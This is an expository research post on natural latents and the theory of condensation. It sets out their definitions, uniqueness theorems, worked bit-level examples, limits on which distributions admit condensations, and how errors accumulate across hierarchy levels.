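Natural latents form a hierarchy when each piece of shared information can be recovered from any single observable that shares it. Sam Eisenstat formalizes this in the theory of condensation and proves that two good hierarchies over the same observables must approximately match. Not every distribution has such a hierarchy, and latents that are natural at each level don't necessarily mediate between the original observables.

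### One common bit and two pair bits

Let A, B, D and N1 to N4 be independent fair bits, and let

```
X1 = (A, B, N1)      X3 = (A, D, N3)
X2 = (A, B, N2)      X4 = (A, D, N4)
```

All four observables share A. The first pair also shares B, the second pair shares D, and each observable has a private bit. Here are the errors of some possible latents under strong redundancy, in bits:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, summed | Sum of errors |
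| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (A,B) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (A,B,D) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Every observable reveals A, but given A, X1 and X2 still share B, and X3 and X4 still share D. Using A alone as the latent therefore leaves a mediation error of 1 bit within each pair. Adding B and D to the latent removes this error, but each observable then lacks one bit of the latent.

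No latent has a smaller sum than A. X1 and X2 each determine B, so any uncertainty about B that remains given Λ leaves them dependent, and I(X1;X2|Λ) ≥ H(B|Λ). But X3 contains no information about B, so its redundancy error is at least 1 − H(B|Λ). These two errors sum to at least 1 bit. The same argument for D, using I(X3;X4|Λ) and the redundancy error for X1, gives another bit.

Under weak redundancy, (A,B,D) is an exact natural latent, because any three observables determine all three bits. But it combines the bits into a single variable, so it doesn't distinguish what all four observables share from what only a pair shares.

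Using smaller groups preserves the distinction. The exact natural latent between X1 and X2 is (A,B), and between X3 and X4 it is (A,D). If we treat these two latents as new observables, the exact natural latent between them is A.

### The redundancy lattice

A commenter on the August 2025 proof suggested classifying each latent by which sets of observables approximately determine it. For A, these sets are {1}, {2}, {3}, and {4}. For B, they are {1} and {2}, and for (A,B,D), they are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, and {2,4}. Strong redundancy corresponds to all single observables, and weak redundancy to all sets that leave out one observable.

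Any set that contains a listed set also determines the latent, so the list needs only the minimal sets. The possible lists form the redundancy lattice, which has 18 elements for three observables, 166 for four and 7,579 for five.

The comment defines only this redundancy condition. It ranks latents higher when they have more sets on their list and fewer observables in each set, and suggests that combining this ranking with mediation could give a notion of Pareto-optimality. It doesn't specify which observables each latent must mediate between, and it proves nothing about existence. The list alone can't identify the right latent, because B and (A,B) have the same list but only (A,B) mediates between X1 and X2.

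The commenter also proposed adding each latent to the observables once we find it, so that later latents can be functions of earlier ones. In the example, A becomes a function of either pair latent. But if we add the pair latents without replacing any of the four observables, the mediation error of A rises from 2 bits to 4, because each new variable repeats a pair bit. A full definition would have to specify which variables a higher latent should make independent.

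### Condensation

In a 2025 paper, Eisenstat gives every latent a scope, the set of observables it helps to explain. There is one latent Λ_J for each non-empty set J of observables, although most of these latents are usually constant. The latents whose scopes include Xi must together determine Xi exactly. One latent is above another if its scope strictly contains the other's.

A set of latents receives a score for every set S of observables:

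score(S) = Σ H(Λ_J | all latents above Λ_J), over every J that overlaps S.

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the score with a library of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of a visitor's questions. The score corresponds to the amount of text the clerk fetches. The entropies are conditional because the clerk always fetches a notebook with those above it, so the notebook doesn't have to repeat their contents.

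The fetched latents determine the observables in S, so score(S) is at least H(X_S), the joint entropy of those observables. A condensation is perfect if score(S) equals H(X_S) for every S, and ε-approximate if score(S) exceeds H(X_S) by at most ε for every S.

In the four-observable example, A gets the scope {1,2,3,4}, B gets {1,2}, D gets {3,4}, and each private bit gets its own observable. The table compares the gaps for this arrangement, in bits, with those for simpler ones:

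| Arrangement | S = {1} | S = {1,2} | S = {1,3} | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shared latents | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| A common to all, the rest private | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (A,B,D) common to all, the rest private | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A common to all, B and D for the pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last arrangement is perfect. The second stores each pair bit twice, and the third requires reading D even for questions about X1.

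Giving the right latent the wrong scope also requires extra bits. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words that share one topic bit and have one private bit each. If the topic's scope covers only the second and third words, the first word must store the topic bit again, and a question about the first two words requires 4 bits instead of 3.

#### The two parts of the gap

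*Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions*, a later post, splits the gap into two terms that cannot be negative. Let L be the collection of latents whose scopes overlap S. Then

score(S) − H(X_S) = [score(S) − H(L)] + H(L|X_S).

The bracketed expression is a KL divergence that measures how much the latents in L depend on each other in ways that the latents above them do not explain. The last term is the uncertainty about L that remains when we know the observables in S. These two terms roughly correspond to the mediation and redundancy errors. In the table, the gaps in the second row come entirely from the first term, and those in the third row come entirely from the second.

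### When two condensations match

Suppose Alice and Bob condense the same observables, Alice with latents Λ_J and Bob with latents Γ_J. Eisenstat proves that if both condensations are perfect, then for every J, Λ_J and the latents above it determine Γ_J and the latents above it, and vice versa.

The latents above are necessary for converting between Alice's and Bob's latents. For example, Bob could replace B with a bit that records whether A and B differ. His condensation would still be perfect, although his pair bit would be independent of Alice's. But anyone who knows A can convert either pair bit into the other.

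The result follows from the inequality showing that mediators determine redunds. When J = {1,2}, X1 and X2 each determine Γ_J in a perfect condensation. Alice's latents that contribute to X1 therefore determine Γ_J, and so do those that contribute to X2. These two collections are independent given the latents they share, so the shared latents mediate between them and must also determine Γ_J. The shared latents are exactly those whose scopes include both X1 and X2. For a larger J, we repeat the step once for each additional observable.

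Eisenstat's theorem for imperfect condensations keeps the error terms and allows more freedom. Choose any sets of observables S1, ..., Sk, and let L be the collection of Alice's latents whose scopes overlap every one of them. Then

H(Γ_J|L) ≤ H(Γ_J|X_S1) + ... + H(Γ_J|X_Sk) + (k−1)μ.

Here μ bounds the mutual information between any two of Alice's collections, given the latents they share. Each collection must include everything above its members in the hierarchy.

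*Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* proves that the gaps bound both kinds of error. If no gap in either condensation exceeds ε, and we take S1, ..., Sk to be the k single observables in J, then μ and each of the k entropies are at most ε, so the total is at most (2k−1)ε. The same bound holds if we add the latents above Γ_J to the left-hand side. In a hierarchy like the example's, Alice and Bob's pair latents would match to within 3ε, and their common latents to within 7ε.

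#### Latents that need many observations

Often no single observable reveals a latent. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) considers many dice of unknown bias, where each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. One sum gives little information about either die's bias, but many sums involving the same die can reveal its bias.

His definition of an almost perfect condensation allows for this. It limits the number of latents and requires μ to be small, but a latent only has to be recoverable from sets that include more than m of the observables in its scope. When m = 0, any one of those observables must be enough to recover the latent, as in strong redundancy. Larger values of m give conditions between strong and weak redundancy. An almost perfect condensation may therefore have a high score for small sets of observables, unlike a condensation with small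 gaps.

Any two almost perfect condensations should still be translatable, meaning that each of one agent's latents is determined by a small group of the other's. If the scopes also differ from each other by more than m observables, the latents should match one to one. Eisenstat describes these results without proofs and would like examples less artificial than the dice.

The requirement that scopes be far apart is hard to meet in hierarchies with many similar scales. Suppose one latent describes a tree's position and another describes the shape of one of its branches. If the branch is nearly as large as the tree, hiding the branch may leave too little to locate the tree, so the two latents are hard to separate.

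A random walk shows that a hierarchy of natural latents need not be unique. We can build one by recording the walk's position at a chosen time near the middle, then at a chosen time within each half, and so on. Given the position at a chosen time, the parts of the walk before and after it are independent, so the Markov condition holds exactly whichever times we choose. Different times give different latents. According to Eisenstat, a few latents from one hierarchy should approximately determine each latent in another, but there is no reason to expect a one-to-one match.

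### From condensations to natural latents and back

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, prove that an ε-approximate condensation provides a weak natural latent over any group of observables. This natural latent is the collection of all latents in the condensation whose scopes include at least two members of the group, and each of its errors is at most ε.

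In the example, the collection is (A,B) for {1,2}, A for {1,3}, and (A,B,D) for all four observables. One condensation therefore gives a weak natural latent for every group without increasing the error further.

To get a strong natural latent for a group, we keep only the latents whose scopes include the whole group. This works if they nearly determine the rest of the collection, so that the group has no lower-level structure. For all four observables, A leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about (B,D), equal to its mediation error.

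Conversely, suppose Λ is a strong, deterministic natural latent with each error at most ε. We can give Λ the scope of all the observables, let each observable be its own private latent, and leave the other latents constant. Then

```
score(S) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi|Λ)                  over i in S
         ≤ H(Λ) + H(X_S|Λ) + ε               mediation
         = H(X_S) + H(Λ|X_S) + ε
         ≤ H(X_S) + 2ε                       redundancy
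```

A natural latent gives a condensation with two levels, and Gillen and Chiang derive the uniqueness of exact natural latents as a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. The construction needs a deterministic latent, which Lorell's theorem provides when there are two observables. In that case, if the smallest sum of errors for any stochastic latent is s, there is a condensation with no gap larger than Cs, where C is the constant factor in Lorell's theorem.

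### Which distributions have a good condensation?

A perfect condensation exists if and only if some choice of latents satisfies three conditions: the latents determine the observables, every observable in J determines Λ_J, and the latents fit a Bayes net in which arrows run from larger scopes to smaller ones. As with exact natural latents, if every combination of values has positive probability, a perfect condensation exists only if the observables are independent.

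Demski points out that some distributions don't even have an approximately perfect condensation, because a quantity called interaction information can be negative. To see why, note that score(S) adds up one non-negative term for each scope that overlaps S. In a perfect condensation, the scores equal the joint entropies, so we can solve for the terms. With three observables, the term for the latent common to all three must be

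H(X1) + H(X2) + H(X3) − H(X1,X2) − H(X1,X3) − H(X2,X3) + H(X1,X2,X3).

For two fair bits and their parity, this is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit, which no conditional entropy can be.

The same equations limit how good an approximate condensation can be. Suppose every gap is at most ε. Any two of the three bits are independent, so the terms for the latents they share total at most 2ε. Summing over the three pairs gives at most 6ε, with the latent common to all three bits counted three times. The scores of the single bits total at least 3, and the score for all three together is at most 2 + ε, so the overlap is at least 1 − ε. Hence 1 − ε ≤ 6ε, and some gap must be at least 1/7 bit. For n independent copies of the triple, the bound rises to n/7 bits.

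The whole triple is nevertheless an exact weak natural latent, so weak natural latents don't guarantee a condensation. The redundancy lattice helps locate the difference, because each latent's list in a perfect condensation contains only single observables, while the parity triple needs a list of pairs. For four observables, only 15 of the lattice's 166 elements are lists of single observables.

Passing the sign test does not guarantee a perfect condensation either. For a fair bit and a noisy copy of it, all the terms are positive, but the pair has no exact natural latent and therefore no perfect condensation.

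No general theorem bounds the smallest achievable gaps, and the theory provides no algorithm for finding the latents. The evidence comes from examples. Gillen and Chiang consider 36 points in four clusters, where the clusters form two groups. Latents for the group centres, the cluster centres and the clusters' common shape give scores close to the joint entropies for most sets of points. The remaining gap is mainly uncertainty about those latents when we see only a few points.

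Kirchner tested the score on eight observations with seven hidden yes-or-no variables in a binary tree. One variable affected all eight observations, two affected four each, and four affected two each. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a neural network's activations into features that are mostly inactive, achieved 86% of the improvement available from the true latents. Kirchner assigned the scopes separately, by measuring which observations each feature carried information about. The experiment did not test whether two high-scoring solutions contain the same latents.

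### How errors accumulate across levels

Instead of finding all the latents together, we could build a hierarchy from the bottom up. Let L1, ..., Lk be latents at one level, each with at most ε bits of uncertainty given the observables X, and let M be a latent that they determine to within δ. Then

```
H(M|X) ≤ H(M,L1,...,Lk|X)
       = H(L1,...,Lk|X) + H(M|L1,...,Lk,X)
       ≤ H(L1|X) + ... + H(Lk|X) + H(M|L1,...,Lk)
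       ≤ kε + δ
```

How fast the error grows over several levels depends on how many lower latents we need to determine each higher one. If any one of them is enough, each level adds at most ε, so the total after ten levels is at most 10ε. If we need two from the level below, each level doubles the accumulated error before adding its own. After ten levels the bound is 1,023ε, or one ε for each latent in the tree. With ε = 0.001 bits, the two bounds are 0.01 bits and about 1 bit. The diagram lemma from *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the same bounds.

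These bounds concern only how well the observables determine the latents, and don't show that M mediates between the observables. Suppose the private bits N1 and N3 in the four-observable example are the same bit. The latents (A,B) between X1 and X2, (A,D) between X3 and X4, and A between those two latents are all still exact, but the two pairs of observables now share a bit that A does not explain. Replacing this bit with a long enough string makes the mediation error arbitrarily large, while every error within the hierarchy stays at zero.

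Condensation handles this case by giving the extra bit the scope {1,3}. That scope crosses the boundary between the pairs, so the scopes no longer form a tree.

A tree does work if each lower latent also mediates between its own group and the other groups. Let G1 and G2 be two groups of observables, let each group determine its latent, L1 or L2, and let each of these latents determine M. Adding the latents to the groups and expanding by the chain rule gives

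```
I(G1;G2|M) ≤ I(G1,L1;G2,L2|M)
           = I(L1;L2|M) + I(G1;L2|M,L1) + I(G1,L1;G2|M,L2)
           ≤ I(L1;L2|M) + I(G1;G2|L1) + I(G1;G2|L2)
```

If the latents are only approximately determined, we add H(L1|G1), H(L2|G2), H(M|L1) and H(M|L2) to the bound. So mediation errors also add, but only if the bound includes the two extra terms I(G1;G2|L1) and I(G1;G2|L2). Naturalness within a group does not limit these terms, and each is 1 bit in the modified example.

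The bound also assumes that a suitable M exists. Two very good lower latents can be noisy copies of each other, and then no higher latent is exactly natural between them. No published theorem shows when natural latents at one level have a good natural latent above them, or when their mediation errors towards the other groups are small.
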